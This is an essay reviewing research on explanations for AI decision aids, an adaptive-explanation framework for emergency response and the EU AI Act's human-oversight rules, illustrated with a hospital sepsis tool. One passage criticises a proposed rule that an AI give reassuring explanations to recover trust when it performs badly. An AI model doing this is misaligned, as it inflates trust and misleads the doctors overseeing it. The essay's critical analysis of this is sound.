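Most of the evidence in Miller's position paper is about the failings of the usual approach. In one study, expert board game players often ignored an AI assistant's recommendations, and adding explanations didn't significantly improve their decisions. The study doesn't show that the players would have read evidence for and against their own moves. Miller also reports that when he asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would prefer, only three chose Bluster. The names alone may have influenced the vote, and preference is a poor guide here because participants in the cognitive forcing experiment least liked the designs that worked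 best.

A fair test would give three groups of doctors the same patient data. The first group would also get a recommendation with reasons, the second would get evidence for and against each diagnosis, and the third would get only the data. If the second and third groups did equally well, any benefit over the first would come from removing the recommendation, and the hospital wouldn't need an AI to select the evidence.

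### Explanations that adapt to the user

Since workload and expertise vary so much, a system could adjust its explanations to the person and the moment. *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments* (Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework for doing this in emergency response. Sensors would record brain activity, heartbeat and eye movements. Software would use these recordings to estimate the user's workload, stress and emotion, and then trust. It would use the result to set the timing, detail and style of explanations.

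Some of the proposed rules are sensible. People under high workload would get short summaries, and those new to a task would get simpler content and more guidance. The AI would give reasons for its actions when its behaviour was hard to predict. The sepsis tool, for example, could show one line per patient during a busy hour and the full list of measurements in a quiet one.

The rule for poor performance is more worrying. When the AI does badly, the framework recommends corrective, fallback or "reassuring explanations to recover trust". Corrections and fallbacks could help the doctor. But if the tool is currently making mistakes, she is right to trust it less, and reassurance would undo that accurate judgement. A system that adapts its explanations to keep trust high could become very effective at creating misplaced trust.

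The software may also misinterpret the sensor data. A doctor's heart may race because a patient is dying rather than because a score confuses her. A simpler system could count the alerts waiting for her, or let her choose how much detail to see. Fernando and colleagues object that people under pressure can give little explicit feedback. That is reasonable, but she could choose the level of detail before her shift.

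The framework is conceptual, so its rules still need testing. Fernando and colleagues cite the Minecraft study as support for tailoring explanations, but that study showed every player the same displays. It suggests that people's needs differ, without testing whether software can detect and meet them. A good experiment would compare adaptive explanations with both short and long fixed ones. If the adaptive explanations beat only the long ones, brevity would be enough to explain the result. Researchers should also measure how often people resist wrong advice, because reassurance alone could raise trust ratings.

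### What European law will require

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the EU AI Act's rules on human oversight of high-risk systems. The provider must supply the system in a way that enables overseers to understand its relevant capacities and limitations, watch for anomalies, and "remain aware of the possible tendency" to over-rely on its output, which the Act calls automation bias. Other clauses cover interpreting the output, overriding it and stopping the system. In human factors terms, the article requires a mental model of the system's limits, awareness of what the system is doing, and some protection against over-reliance.

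None of these requirements apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July 2026. Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act itself, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they fall under EU product law. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) gives the later date for AI covered by the medical device rules, so that date would apply to the sepsis tool if the tool counts as a medical device.

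Systems already on the market by then come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A tool that its developer retrains every quarter could therefore come under the Act if retraining counts as a significant design change.

The rules for medical AI may also change again. The July regulation lets the Commission limit requirements, including Article 14, where product law already gives equivalent protection. Taylor Wessing's *AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* describes a separate proposal from December 2025 that would make device law the main framework. Caleaeuropeana.ro's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that on 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's public health committee supported removing duplicate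 requirements for medical AI while keeping human oversight rules for high-risk devices. The committee's position is not yet law.

The legal paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. For example, the sepsis tool's developer can explain its limits well, but the hospital decides how many patients each doctor covers. A doctor covering 60 patients may follow a doubtful score because she has no time to examine the patient.

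Awareness of automation bias is also a weak standard. A doctor could correctly say that people tend to rely on AI too much, then follow every wrong ranking that night. A warning on the login screen might make her more aware without changing what she does. To find out whether its oversight works, a hospital would have to put some wrong rankings into a simulated night shift and count how many she catches.
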